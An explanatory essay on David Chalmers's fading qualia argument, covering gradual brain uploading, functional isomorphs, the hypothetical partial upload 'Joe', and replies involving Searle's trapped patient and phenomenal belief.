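# Whether a partly uploaded person could lose consciousness gradually and not know it

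## The scenario of gradual uploading and the terms it needs

Gradual uploading is a hypothetical procedure that replaces the parts of a human brain, one at a time, with electronic parts that do the same job, until none of the original brain remains. Philosophers of mind use it to ask what consciousness depends on. A person who is conscious at the start either remains conscious with a silicon brain or loses consciousness along the way. The second possibility raises the question of what losing it would be like.

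The most widely discussed version is nanotransfer, which the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Mind Uploading* (2014). One or more tiny devices, perhaps robots, enter the brain. Each attaches to a single neuron and learns to simulate how it responds to its inputs and which other cells it connects to. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron. It may leave the neuron's receptors and effectors (the parts that receive and send signals) in place and transfer the processing between them to a computer by radio. The device then repeats the procedure on other neurons until an emulation has replaced every one. The process might take hours or years.

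In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) had earlier worked through a version with silicon chips, whose middle stages are easier to picture. The first chip is surrounded by living cells, so it needs transducers to convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form and to convert the chip's results back. When a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can connect digitally, without transducers between them. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only outside it and along its border. If the glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, also matter, chips replace them too.

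Suppose a schoolteacher undergoes the procedure over a year while carrying on with her life. Each new part does what the old part did and interacts with its neighbours in the same way, so she behaves exactly as she would have with her brain intact. She marks homework and remembers her sister's birthday. If a friend asks whether she is still conscious, she says that of course she is. Between the first replacement and the last, she is a partial upload, meaning a person in whom electronic parts do some of the brain's work.

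The scenario assumes that perfect replacement parts are possible. Chalmers grants that this is a substantive assumption, since if some neurons behave in ways that no computation can reproduce, no computer could replace them. He makes the assumption to ask what would follow. Whether the person at the end would be the same person as at the beginning is a separate question, because someone could be conscious without being the original.

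### Consciousness, function and self-knowledge

A person is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that person. For example, a dentist's drill does the same work on a tooth with or without a local anaesthetic, but the patient feels pain only if the tooth isn't numbed. That pain is a conscious experience. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of such experiences, such as the way a toothache hurts or coffee smells.

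Chalmers points out that we have no "consciousness meter", an instrument that detects consciousness directly. He thinks missing equipment is only part of the problem, because we do not seem able to learn from even a complete physical description of a mouse what it is like to be one, or whether it is like anything at all. This is largely why the discussion relies so heavily on imagined cases.

A functional isomorph of a system is a second system whose parts have the same pattern of causes and effects, whatever they are made of. For example, a staircase lamp might have one switch at the top of the stairs and another at the bottom, where flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. An electrician could build it with brass contacts, or with touch sensors and transistors. Both versions have two switches with two positions each, and the same rule determines from those positions whether the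 lamp is on. At that level of description, they are functional isomorphs.

For brains the idea needs more care. Chalmers defines a functional organization by a number of components, a range of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency relations. In symbols, let s_i(t) be the state of component i at time t, and let x(t) be the input to the system. Each component then has a rule

s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_1(t), …, s_n(t), x(t)),

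and the system's output has a rule

y(t+1) = g(s_1(t), …, s_n(t)).

Two systems share this organization if their components, and the states of those components, can be paired so that the same rules apply to both. The rules don't specify whether the components are made of carbon or silicon.

Whether two systems match depends on how finely one divides them. At a very coarse grain, a brain is just two interacting hemispheres, and many things quite unlike a brain would match it. Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of single neurons probably suffices. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question. Otherwise a sleeping twin might count as an isomorph of her waking sister, though she does not share her sister's experiences.

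A partial upload goes on forming beliefs in the sense of functional judgements, which are beliefs identified by their causes and effects. For example, a woman sees drops on the window, picks up an umbrella and tells her husband that it is raining. Her functional judgement that it is raining is whatever state inside her was caused by seeing the drops and led her to pick up the umbrella and speak. An isomorph has a state with exactly those causes and effects, so it makes the same judgement, whether or not it has any conscious experience in doing so.

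Introspection is whatever process a person uses to form judgements about their own current experience. When an optician's patient reads a letter off the chart, she makes a judgement about the chart. When the optician swaps the lenses and asks which one makes the letters look sharper, the patient has to attend to how the letters look to her, so she answers by introspection. Introspective judgements have causes and effects, as other judgements do. A partial upload therefore makes the same introspective judgements that the original person would have made, in the functional sense of "judgement", but those judgements may or may not still be true.

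### What the scenario is meant to help settle

Philosophers disagree about what a system needs in order to be conscious. Biological theorists, in Chalmers's classification, hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists hold that the right causal organization is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, functionalists' general approach to the mind is that causal roles define mental states, "not … the stuff (neurons, transistors) that plays those roles". If the biological theorists are right, by the end of the year uploading will have left the schoolteacher's family with a convincing replica that feels nothing.

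John Searle, probably the best-known critic of functionalism, fits only partly into the biological camp. In *Scientific American*, Searle (1990) allowed that it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. It might also turn out to be impossible, he wrote, "but we certainly do not know that yet". He objected to the idea that a machine could think simply because it runs a program. So a person can doubt that an upload would be conscious without believing that consciousness requires cells. They need only believe that the material matters in some way beyond the pattern of causes and effects.

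Each side appeals to intuition. Ned Block imagined the population of China arranged to reproduce the functional organization of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Searle made a similar point with water pipes and wind machines. Chalmers regards the exchange as a stand-off, replying that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to experience, and yet they do.

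Chalmers's first reason for siding with the functionalists is that no one knows how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and no one has found a difference in principle between them. This is a fair reason not to rule out conscious silicon, but a much weaker reason to accept it, and Chalmers treats it only as grounds for a default attitude that needs further support. He looks for that support in gradual uploading. He connects a brain to a very different system through a long series of tiny steps and asks about the consciousness of the people in the middle, rather than comparing only the two ends.

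Chalmers wants to establish the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same conscious experiences as that system. If the original sees a vivid red and has a headache, the isomorph sees a red that looks the same and has a headache that feels the same. Many properties, such as the wetness of a rainstorm, do not carry over to a simulation. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organization, and Chalmers holds that consciousness carries over in the same way.

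The principle is a claim about natural possibility, or what the laws of nature in our world allow. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, a paper by Mogensen that is critical of Chalmers, defines the principle as the claim that the isomorph has the same experiences in any "nomologically possible" world, meaning any world that the laws of nature permit. Logical possibility is a much looser standard, which requires only that a description not contradict itself. A dropped cup that floats up to the ceiling is logically possible, but the law of gravity rules it out. Chalmers accepts that a silicon isomorph with no experience is logically possible too, but he denies that one could exist under the laws we actually have.

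The principle makes organization sufficient for consciousness as a matter of natural law. The fact that we can imagine an unconscious upload therefore doesn't refute it, just as the fact that we can imagine a world without relativity doesn't refute Einstein. The principle is also weaker than some functionalists would like, because it leaves open whether consciousness consists in organization or is something further that always comes with it.

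### The thought experiment before Chalmers

The case first became prominent in an argument about understanding, and only later came to be mainly about experience. In 1980 Searle published his Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers pass for those of a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of them. In one reply that Searle considered, a program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He answered by imagining water pipes and valves arranged like the speaker's neurons, and thought it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese.

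Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, responded in the same journal. He imagined chips replacing more and more of the cells in a person's brain, each with the same input and output as the cell it replaced. The person would keep talking, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Pylyshyn presented this as a consequence of Searle's view that meaning depends on the particular material of the brain, not as his own prediction, to show how astonishing that view is.

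In *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply*, a commentary in the same journal, Steven Savitt used neural replacement to argue for the reply about copying a brain's nerve firings. Chalmers dates it to 1980 in a footnote, but it appeared in 1982.

Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, gave the most elaborate early version of the case. Homunculi, or tiny people, replace the neurons of a man called Fred, who goes about his business for days between operations. After "a trillion or so operations" nothing remains of the original matter of his brain. By then most of the homunculi have no neurons to work with, and they keep the system going by calling out to one another the states the missing neurons would have been in. The rest read and adjust the input and output neurons that still connect Fred to the world. Cuda aimed the story at physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism.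 They think that the mind is wholly physical but that neurons are somehow special in being able to produce it.

Searle used the replacement case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) to argue that experience and outward behaviour can vary independently. In one of his versions, the patient's consciousness shrinks while the patient's voice continues as normal.

Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?* also sets out a direct argument from replacement to functionalism. If a gadget with the same causal role can replace one part of the brain without changing experience, then gadgets can replace the next part, and eventually all of them, in the same way. A determined biological theorist will reject the first step, holding that the person may lose a little experience with each replacement without showing it in their behaviour.

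Chalmers addressed this opponent in his 1995 paper. He argued that the loss would leave some people in the middle of the series badly mistaken about their own experience, which he found very hard to believe. He repeated the argument in his 1996 book, *The Conscious Mind*. Mogensen sets out to resist it, but considers it the strongest argument for the view that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. In 2010 Chalmers applied the same reasoning to uploading in an article on the prospect of superhuman machine intelligence, and the part on uploading appeared separately in 2014. In the early papers he had asked about a law of nature, but by 2010 he was also asking whether a person who cares about staying conscious has reason to refuse the procedure.

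The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another patient, Otto, whose neurons fail one after another. Surgeons fit an artificial neuron beside each, and Searle unknowingly operates them all by radio from his Chinese room. No one else will notice a difference. Otto will certainly not report one, because his speech depends on the same pattern of causes as before, and he will not judge that there is one, in the functional sense of "judge". But suppose the biological theorists are right and Otto's experience has dwindled with each operation, until he sees only faint smudges of colour where he used to see a bright street. He reasons as well as ever, and when his doctor asks about his eyesight, he sincerely answers that everything looks as vivid as always. Could a partial upload be conscious, rational and this badly wrong about his own experience?

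## How the argument moves from fading to self-ignorance

Chalmers argues indirectly that an upload would be conscious. He supposes that it would not be, and works back to a person partway through the procedure who is wrong about his own experience to a degree that Chalmers finds incredible. Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that if a functional isomorph without experience is empirically (that is, naturally) possible, then so is fading. The second is that fading is not empirically possible. It follows that a functional isomorph without experience is not empirically possible either.

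In full, the argument has nine steps:

1. A conscious person can go through gradual uploading with the brain's functional organization intact throughout. (Stipulated.)
2. The finished upload is not conscious. (Supposed for the sake of argument.)
3. Then consciousness either disappears suddenly at one replacement or fades over many. (Inferred from 1 and 2.)
4. Consciousness does not disappear suddenly. (Rests on plausibility.)
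5. So consciousness fades, and some partial upload, Joe, is conscious but has badly degraded experience. (Inferred from 3 and 4.)
6. Joe reports and believes that his experience is as rich as the original person's. (Inferred from 1, if beliefs are functional judgements.)
7. So Joe, who is rational and has no malfunction, is systematically wrong about his own experience. (Inferred from 1, 5 and 6.)
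8. No rational conscious being without a malfunction is systematically wrong about its own experience. (Rests on plausibility.)
9. Steps 7 and 8 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 2 is false and the finished upload is conscious. (Inferred.)

The stipulation in step 1 can be disputed. In the blog post *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites Rosa Cao, Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith for the objection that a strict functional duplicate of a brain in silicon is probably impossible. Neurons rely on low-level mechanisms, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, that other chemistry may be unable to reproduce. Mogensen points out that organizational invariance could still be true, because it requires only that any such duplicate would have the same experiences as the original. But that would be little comfort to someone deciding whether to have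 her neurons replaced with silicon.

In a note to his 2010 article, Chalmers argues that the two ways of losing consciousness in step 3, fading and sudden disappearance, are the only ones. Suppose we could measure the complexity of a conscious state, for instance by counting the bits of information in a person's conscious visual field. The measure is high for an ordinary person and zero for an unconscious system. Across the series, it must either pass through values in between, which is fading, or skip them, which is sudden disappearance.

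In step 4, Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance because replacing one neuron would have to wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. In step 6, Joe's reports follow from his being a functional isomorph, but his beliefs follow only if a functional account of belief is correct. Searle imagined a patient who inwardly realizes that he is going blind while his voice says that he can see. Step 8 is the accuracy principle, which Chalmers offers as a generalization from the conscious beings we know. An opponent who accepts the set-up and the functional account of belief therefore has to reject either step 4 or step 8.

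### Joe at the basketball game

Chalmers begins with himself at a basketball game. Fans are shouting, the air smells of junk food, he has a throbbing headache, and the players wear bright red and yellow. Mogensen calls this person Dave. Robot, Chalmers's name for the finished silicon system at the other end of the series, takes in the same scene and by hypothesis experiences nothing. Joe is halfway between Dave and Robot.

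Joe sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and has only the mildest twinge where Dave has a headache. Chalmers offers these details as illustrations. Joe's colours might instead have darkened almost to black, and red could probably fade in ways we cannot conceive of. But Chalmers insists that experience must lose both its brightness and its finer distinctions before it vanishes. If it kept either until the end, the last step would be a sudden disappearance after all.

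Joe says everything that Dave says. He exclaims over the vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise. He also judges, in the functional sense, that the uniforms look vivid to him and that his head is throbbing. Chalmers concludes that Joe is "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience" and cannot get back in touch with it. Concentrating harder would not help, because Joe would attend to the uniforms exactly as Dave would and give the same answer.

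As Chalmers acknowledges, consciousness does fade when a person falls asleep, and it presumably gets dimmer as we go back along the evolutionary line from humans to trilobites. In these cases the creature's abilities decline too. A drowsy man does not believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences unless he has started to dream, and then he may well be having them. A dog experiences colour less richly than we do and is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's case is peculiar because his experience has faded while his abilities have stayed exactly the same.

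### Dimming, lost distinctions and missing senses

How badly Joe misjudges his experience depends on what it has lost. In the simplest case it has lost only intensity, so every colour is paler, every sound quieter and every pain milder than Dave's. Joe is then wrong about how strong his experiences are, but he may still be right that the whistle sounds louder than the squeak of shoes, or that the red shirts look different from the yellow. Chalmers calls Joe "systematically wrong about everything that he is experiencing", which slightly overstates the error if his experience has only dimmed.

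Tepid pink may also be the wrong picture of fading. In another blog post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel remarks that an experience of pink seems to differ from an experience of red in its content, without being any less of an experience. He doesn't press the point, because he thinks borderline consciousness is difficult or impossible to imagine anyway. Still, the example needs care. Someone who pictures Joe looking at a pink shirt and calling it red is picturing a man who is fully conscious and wrong about a colour, which may seem more absurd than actual fading would.

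Joe might instead lose distinctions. Chalmers gives the example of colour experience shrinking from three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness) to black and white. Suppose, for illustration, that a person can experience 100 steps of each dimension. A single point in the visual field can then look a million different ways, and specifying one takes about 20 bits (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9). If only brightness still varies, the point can look 100 ways, and specifying one takes about 6.6 bits.

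A partial upload in this condition could sort socks by colour correctly, because the mechanisms that respond to different wavelengths still work. He would say that a green sock and a brown one look quite different to him, even though both would be the same grey in his experience. So he would be wrong about whether the two socks look different at all, which is a worse mistake than overrating how vivid they are.

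A whole sense might also go missing, so that the person hears but has no visual experience. This could depend on the order of the operations. Mogensen considers a surgeon who replaces all the neurons that encode visual information before touching any others. One might expect the patient to end up with Dave's sounds, smells and headache but nothing visual, though Mogensen argues that a biological theorist need not accept that description. If that description is correct, the patient is right about his headache and the noise, but when he says that he can see the ball dropping through the net, he is claiming a kind of experience that he does not have.

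Chalmers observes that if replacement gradually turned red experiences into blue ones and left everything else about them alone, people in the middle of the series would not be systematically wrong. They would experience the distinctions they claimed to experience, and the experiences they called intense could well be intense. Joe is mistaken because his experience has lost strength or structure that he still attributes to it. The argument about Joe depends on this kind of error, so it cannot show that an upload's red looks the same as the original's. Chalmers uses a separate thought experiment for that.

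### Five stages of one replacement

The table shows illustrative stages in Dave's experience of the noise through the series. The argument does not determine how much experience would remain at any given percentage, or require it to decline evenly.

| Share of brain replaced | Report | Functional judgement | Experience, if consciousness fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Dave) | "It's deafening in here" | That the noise sounds deafening | A deafening roar |
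| 25% | "It's deafening in here" | That the noise sounds deafening | A loud but slightly muffled roar |
| 50% (Joe) | "It's deafening in here" | That the noise sounds deafening | A distant rumble |
| 75% | "It's deafening in here" | That the noise sounds deafening | A barely audible murmur |
| 100% (Robot) | "It's deafening in here" | That the noise sounds deafening | None |

The person keeps judging and reporting that the noise is deafening while his experience of it fades, so the mismatch grows with every replacement. At 25 per cent he is exaggerating slightly. By 75 per cent he sincerely calls a murmur deafening. At 100 per cent, Robot still judges that the noise sounds deafening but has no experience of sound.

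Chalmers thinks Robot is less of a problem than Joe for anyone who denies that uploads are conscious. When "all is dark inside", he says, it may be reasonable to suppose that a system could be so misguided, because in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong. Robot's judgement has the causes and effects of a belief about experience, but Robot has no experience to misread. Joe does experience the noise, and he misjudges that experience. The accuracy principle is about conscious beings, so Joe would be a clear exception to it and Robot is not, however false its reports are.

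Chalmers has another reason not to rest his case on Robot. As Schwitzgebel points out, the argument is addressed to someone who has not yet decided whether Robot is conscious. She must already doubt that Robot's reports are a reliable sign of experience, or she would not need the argument. Telling her that Robot can't be unconscious because it would then be wrong about itself assumes what she is unsure about. Joe is more useful because she and Chalmers agree that he is conscious, at least once she has granted that consciousness would fade.

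### The 1995 and 2010 versions

Chalmers returned to the argument in 2010 with the same structure but milder language. Joe and the basketball game do not appear. The earlier paper described Joe as "utterly" out of touch, while the later article describes a conscious system as "deeply out of touch with its own conscious experience". In 1995 Chalmers stressed that Joe was rational and free of any malfunction, and he answered the objection that real patients sometimes make errors like Joe's. The 2010 article calls fading implausible and leaves the defence of the accuracy principle to the 1995 paper, which it cites for a more in-depth version of the argument.

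The 1995 and 2010 versions also involve slightly different mistakes. In 1995, Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, since he judges that the shirts look bright red to him when they look pink. In 2010, Chalmers says it is plausible that the partly faded system "will not believe that anything has changed". Being wrong about change is less remarkable. A man whose hearing declines over twenty years may sincerely say that it is as good as ever, because he can compare it only with a memory. An opponent could accept fading fairly easily if it required only missing a slow change. The 1995 version is harder to accept, because Joe's mistake about how the shirt in front of him looks doesn't depend on memory. The two versions are compatible, though, and a partial upload who had faded would make both mistakes.

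Fading also has a narrower meaning in the later article, where a faded state is less complex than the original. Lost distinctions and missing senses count as fading on this definition, but pure dimming may not. A picture that grew paler all over but kept its million shades would still take 20 bits at each point. Chalmers can reply that a series ending in no experience must lose its distinctions at some point. This means an opponent cannot avoid the 2010 argument just by saying that Joe's experience is weak but otherwise intact.

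### A cost to the opponent

The argument is easily confused with a simpler step-by-step induction. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents gradual replacement in this simpler form, much as Zuboff did, reasoning that if the first chip leaves consciousness unchanged, so do all the rest. This kind of reasoning is known to be unreliable, because taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but taking grains repeatedly eventually leaves none.

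Chalmers denies that his argument assumes a single replacement makes no difference to experience. He allows, for the sake of argument, that each replacement might remove a little consciousness, and then objects that the people partway through the process would be implausible. So a biological theorist who says that each replacement does remove a little has not yet answered him. She still has to accept that someone like Joe, who is partway through, could exist.

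She can do so without contradicting herself. Chalmers says that fading may be logically possible and that he has no proof of organizational invariance. He doesn't think proof is generally available in this area, where one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that only one conscious being exists. He offers a "plausibility argument" instead, which shows opponents that their position has less plausible consequences than they might have expected. He compares it to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum mechanics seems to imply that a cat is neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. The thought experiment does not settle which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some do so better than others.

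The cost can be put in terms of probability. If the set-up and the functional account of belief are correct, the finished upload can be unconscious only if consciousness disappears suddenly or a mistaken Joe is possible. So

P(upload unconscious) ≤ P(sudden disappearance) + P(mistaken Joe).

Suppose a neurologist starts out 60 per cent confident that a silicon brain would feel nothing. Considering the other two possibilities separately, she gives sudden disappearance 2 per cent and a mistaken Joe 5 per cent. These numbers are inconsistent, because if silicon feels nothing, one of those two possibilities must be true, and together she gives them only 7 per cent. She might conclude that the upload is probably conscious, or she might decide that she dismissed Joe too quickly and raise her 5 per cent. Either change could make her numbers consistent. Chalmers's argument therefore requires her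 to be surer that Joe is impossible than that silicon feels nothing. A reader who is surer that silicon feels nothing can conclude instead that Joe is possible.

The argument also becomes harder to accept as it covers more systems. None of its steps depends on silicon, and Chalmers extends them to brains run by tiny people, as in Cuda's story. These people could take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk is doing all the work. If the causal organization survives, the same reasoning implies that the whole system of clerk and records is conscious, though not that the clerk has its experiences. Many readers will find that harder to believe than Joe's case. For them the extension counts against the argument, since rejecting Joe's case would commit them to it.

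Chalmers also asks what we would say if partial uploads became common. Suppose hospitals repaired damaged visual areas with silicon circuits, and a third of a town's adults had some of this work done, with most going no further. On the fading view, everyone whose experience had noticeably degraded would be in Joe's position. A bus driver might brake at every red light and say that she sees it perfectly well, though her experience may be in shades of grey. Thousands of her neighbours would have "a highly degraded consciousness" while swearing that nothing had changed. An opponent who accepts one such bizarre case in a thought experiment would have to accept the same about people she knows.

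Chalmers predicts that few people would seriously believe that experience had faded in friends and relatives who were behaving normally. He is probably right, but the friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not their experience had faded, so the prediction gives little extra reason to think people would be correct. He grants that it is still logically possible that the process would be turning everyone into zombies, who act like conscious people but experience nothing. By then, he says, this would seem like supposing that people of a different ethnicity or gender are zombies. The comparison is not quite fair to the biological theorist, because people of every ethnicity and gender have brains made of living cells, while the bus driver's brain is partly silicon.

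## Why the partial upload would report and believe that nothing has changed

A bus driver whose visual areas are partly silicon would tell her optician that a red card looks bright red, whatever had happened to her experience. Light from the card reaches her retina, which sends signals along the optic nerve to her visual areas. Cells there respond differently to red than to other colours, and their activity influences other areas that produce a description. Those areas then influence the ones that control her tongue, lips and larynx, and she says, "It's bright red."

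Suppose one neuron in this chain fires whenever at least three of its five inputs are active. (A real neuron has far more inputs and a more complicated rule.) If a chip replaces it and fires under exactly the same conditions, with the same delay, the next neuron receives the same signals as before. That neuron then does what it would have done anyway, and so does every cell after it, down to the muscles. The same is true if chips replace a billion neurons in this way.

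The rules that define a functional organization make this argument precise. Suppose the driver's partly silicon brain and the brain she would otherwise have had start in corresponding states at time t, with the same input x(t). Each component follows the same rule f_i in both brains, so their states also correspond at t+1. The rule g gives the same output in both, so the optician hears the same words and asks the same next question. The inputs therefore keep matching, and the same reasoning applies at t+2 and every later step. If neurons behave partly at random, the chips have to match their probabilities, and the two brains are then equally likely to produce any given remark.

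Pober and Schwitzgebel conclude in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that someone with perfect replacement parts would inevitably report that she is conscious and has never noticed a change. More precisely, she would say whatever she would have said with her original brain. If a cataract clouds her eye during the year, she will complain that everything looks blurred, as she would have without the chips.

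If the replacement part is perfect, the driver will still say "bright" even if the part contributes no experience of brightness. This holds whether or not her experience used to cause her to say it, because if experience influences what neurons do, a perfect replacement must have the effects that the neuron would have had under that influence.

### Noticing a change

To notice that red looks duller than it did last year, the driver has to remember how it looked then, judge how it looks now, and compare the two. Brains store memories largely in the strengths of the connections between neurons, so a perfect replacement part has to take over those strengths and go on adjusting them as the neuron would have. Her memory of last year's red therefore affects her thinking as it would have without the replacement, and so does her judgement about the card in front of her. The parts of her brain that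 compare the two receive the same signals as they would have otherwise, and detect no difference.

Remembering may also involve experience, as when she pictures the brake lights on her old bus. Her half-silicon brain now has to produce that image, so if her experience has faded, the image may well have faded too. She would then be comparing a pale image with a pale card. A diary wouldn't help either, because she might read that she once found the new buses "a fierce red", look at the buses in the depot and agree.

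She would not notice the change even if it were sudden. In his other thought experiment, about whether red things could look blue to an upload, Chalmers imagines having a silicon circuit installed in his head as a backup for at most a tenth of his brain. The circuit is a functional isomorph of the neurons it can replace, and a switch determines which of the two is in use. If silicon produces blue experiences where neurons produce red ones, the apple on his desk turns from red to blue in his experience when he flips the switch, and back to red when he flips it again. He is paying full attention, and he only needs to remember what the apple looked like a second ago. But his functional organization is the same as if he had not touched the switch, so he shows no surprise and his attention doesn't waver. For the same reason, he would not notice if the switch turned vivid red into faint pink.

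### From reports to beliefs

The set-up guarantees that a partial upload's reports and functional judgements match those the original person would have made, including judgements she keeps to herself. If the driver privately thinks her brother sings badly but always praises him, her opinion still affects what happens in her brain, and a copy that matches her neuron by neuron reproduces that effect.

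The claim that she has the same beliefs in every sense of "belief" goes further, and Chalmers says only that Joe misjudges his experience "on a functional construal of judgment". This leaves room for opponents, who could hold that a partial upload has new beliefs that contradict what she says, or that the content of her old beliefs changed as her experience faded.

### Searle's trapped patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle imagines a patient who forms new beliefs as silicon replaces his brain. The patient is amazed to find that he is losing control of what he does. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind." Instead he hears his own voice say that there is a red object in front of him. His experience shrinks until nothing is left, while his behaviour stays the same.

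This patient knows that his experience is fading, so he is no exception to the accuracy principle. If partial uploads were like him, their consciousness could fade without their being wrong about it, and the false reports would come from bodies they no longer controlled.

Chalmers replies that the system has no room for the new beliefs. A belief must make a difference to some process in the system, he argues, even if it never affects behaviour. An ordinary paralysed patient who is terrified differs in brain activity from one who is calm. But the remaining neurons of Searle's patient are in exactly the states that would have supported the usual thoughts of a man enjoying a basketball game. Searle can't attribute the terror to the silicon either, since he would hardly say that the chips have thoughts of their own. That leaves only some interaction between neurons and silicon that makes no difference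 to the processing, which Chalmers calls magical.

The content of the new beliefs is also hard to explain. Chalmers grants that replacing neurons with chips might seem able to turn a few red experiences blue. But Searle's account requires the patient's thoughts to change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" The same pattern of activity would have to amount to pleasure in neurons and to despair once chips had replaced some of them, and no one has suggested why the material should affect the meaning.

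Searle could defend the case if he accepted a view of belief that allowed it. A dualist, who thinks that the mind is not physical, could say that a separate mind watches the fading with horror but can no longer control the body. Chalmers concedes that a very strong form of dualism would allow this. But this defense does not help a biological theorist, who thinks that chips threaten consciousness precisely because the brain produces the mind.

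Searle might do better to appeal to the view that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is chemically different from water. A man there could be a functional duplicate of a man on Earth and still have different beliefs, because each thinks about the liquid on his own planet. Perhaps silicon could likewise change the content of beliefs that nearby neurons carry. But the two men differ only in what their thoughts refer to, and both drink from the lake when they are thirsty. Searle's patient, by contrast, has acquired amazement and a desire to cry out, which are new states of mind that play a new role in his life.

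A third possibility is that real beliefs are conscious thoughts, and that only neurons can produce them. This is probably closest to what a biological theorist would want to say. But replacing neurons should then take thoughts away, so the view gives no reason to expect the patient to gain new ones, let alone thoughts that accurately track what the surgeons are doing to him. A biological theorist should predict that his thinking dwindles along with his eyesight and that he never becomes horrified at what is happening.

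Chalmers's reply is therefore convincing against the case of the trapped patient. It doesn't show that a partial upload keeps all of the original person's beliefs, because a belief could disappear or change its content without the upload forming a new, opposing belief.

### When an experience is part of a belief

Some philosophers, including Chalmers, hold that a belief about an experience can contain that experience. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), he starts with cases in which a person attends to an experience and forms a concept of it from the experience itself. For example, a man with an unfamiliar ache might concentrate on it and think that it feels like *this*. The ache supplies the content of "this", so if the ache had felt different, he would have had a different belief.

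In Chalmers's notation the belief has the form E = R. The concept E picks out whatever quality the man is attending to. The quality itself provides the content of the concept R, which Chalmers pictures as having a slot that the quality fills. When both concepts come from a single act of attention, he calls the result a direct phenomenal belief, and it cannot be false. Similarly, a decorator who cuts a square from an evenly coloured wall, holds it up and says that the wall is this colour is bound to be right. Her statement is still informative, since the wall might have been any other colour.

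On this account, functional duplicates could differ in what they believe. Chalmers takes Frank Jackson's case of Mary, a scientist who has seen only black, white and grey, and imagines a physically identical twin whose experiences of red and green are swapped. When they first see a tomato, each comes to believe that tomatoes look like *this*, but their beliefs are different. In this paper, Chalmers discusses what we can conceive of without contradiction, so he can still hold that the laws of nature give real duplicates the same experiences and beliefs. But the argument about Joe supposes that his experience has faded while his organization hasn't changed. If that could happen, some of his beliefs would change too.

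This still doesn't allow for the trapped patient, who realizes that he is going blind. A new quality can become part of a belief that the person was going to form anyway, but it can't produce the additional thought that he is going blind. Chalmers points out that a direct phenomenal belief is never a belief that one lacks an experience.

Joe looks at the red shirts, attends to his experience and thinks that they look like *this* to him. Here "this" refers to the tepid pink he experiences, so his belief is true. Dave, in his place, would have a different belief that was also true. Joe is therefore right about some of what he experiences, and "utterly out of touch" is too strong. He is in touch with his experience whenever he forms a belief of this kind, though he could never tell anyone what the belief contains, because he and Dave would express their beliefs in the same words.

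Joe also believes that the shirts look bright red to him, but the account gives much less reason to think this belief is true. Most beliefs about experience apply a concept that the person already had, and Chalmers accepts that such beliefs can be false. For example, someone expecting a burn may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. Whether Joe is making a similar mistake depends on what his concept of bright red now refers to. If it still refers to the quality he experienced before the operations, his belief is false and he is as ignorant as Chalmers said in 1995.

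But the concept may have shifted. Chalmers suggests that after an experience ends, the content of the concept it leaves behind depends on faint traces of the experience in thought and on the person's disposition to recognize the quality again. After a year of operations, Joe's traces may be faint traces of pink, and he would recognize pink as the look of a red shirt. It is just as uncertain what he means by "red experience". He might mean the kind of experience that red things usually cause in the people around him, in which case what he says is false if most of them have ordinary brains. Or he might mean the kind that red things usually cause in him, in which case what he says could be true, at least once the change was no longer recent.

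Reinterpretation of this kind cannot easily excuse mistakes about whether two experiences differ. The partial upload in the earlier example says that a green sock and a brown one look quite different to him, though he experiences both as the same grey. He can attend to each in turn and form a true belief that it looks like *this*. The two concepts he expresses with "this" then have the same content, but he thinks their contents differ. Chalmers explicitly allows that such comparisons can be wrong. The mistake would disappear only if "different" had come to mean "the same", and nothing about the operations would give it that meaning. So even if the account excuses Joe for calling pink bright red, it does not excuse him for claiming distinctions that his experience lacks. Some partial upload will make these claims, because consciousness must lose its distinctions at some point before it disappears.

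In other cases the person may lack the belief altogether. Chalmers concludes that a zombie looking at a flower probably has an empty concept of how the flower looks, because it has no experience to give the concept content. Similarly, if a partial upload could hear but had no visual experience, his thought that the ball looks like *this* would have no content, so it would not be a false belief. Unlike a zombie, though, he would have other experiences and know what experience is, so he could still falsely believe that he was having some visual experience.

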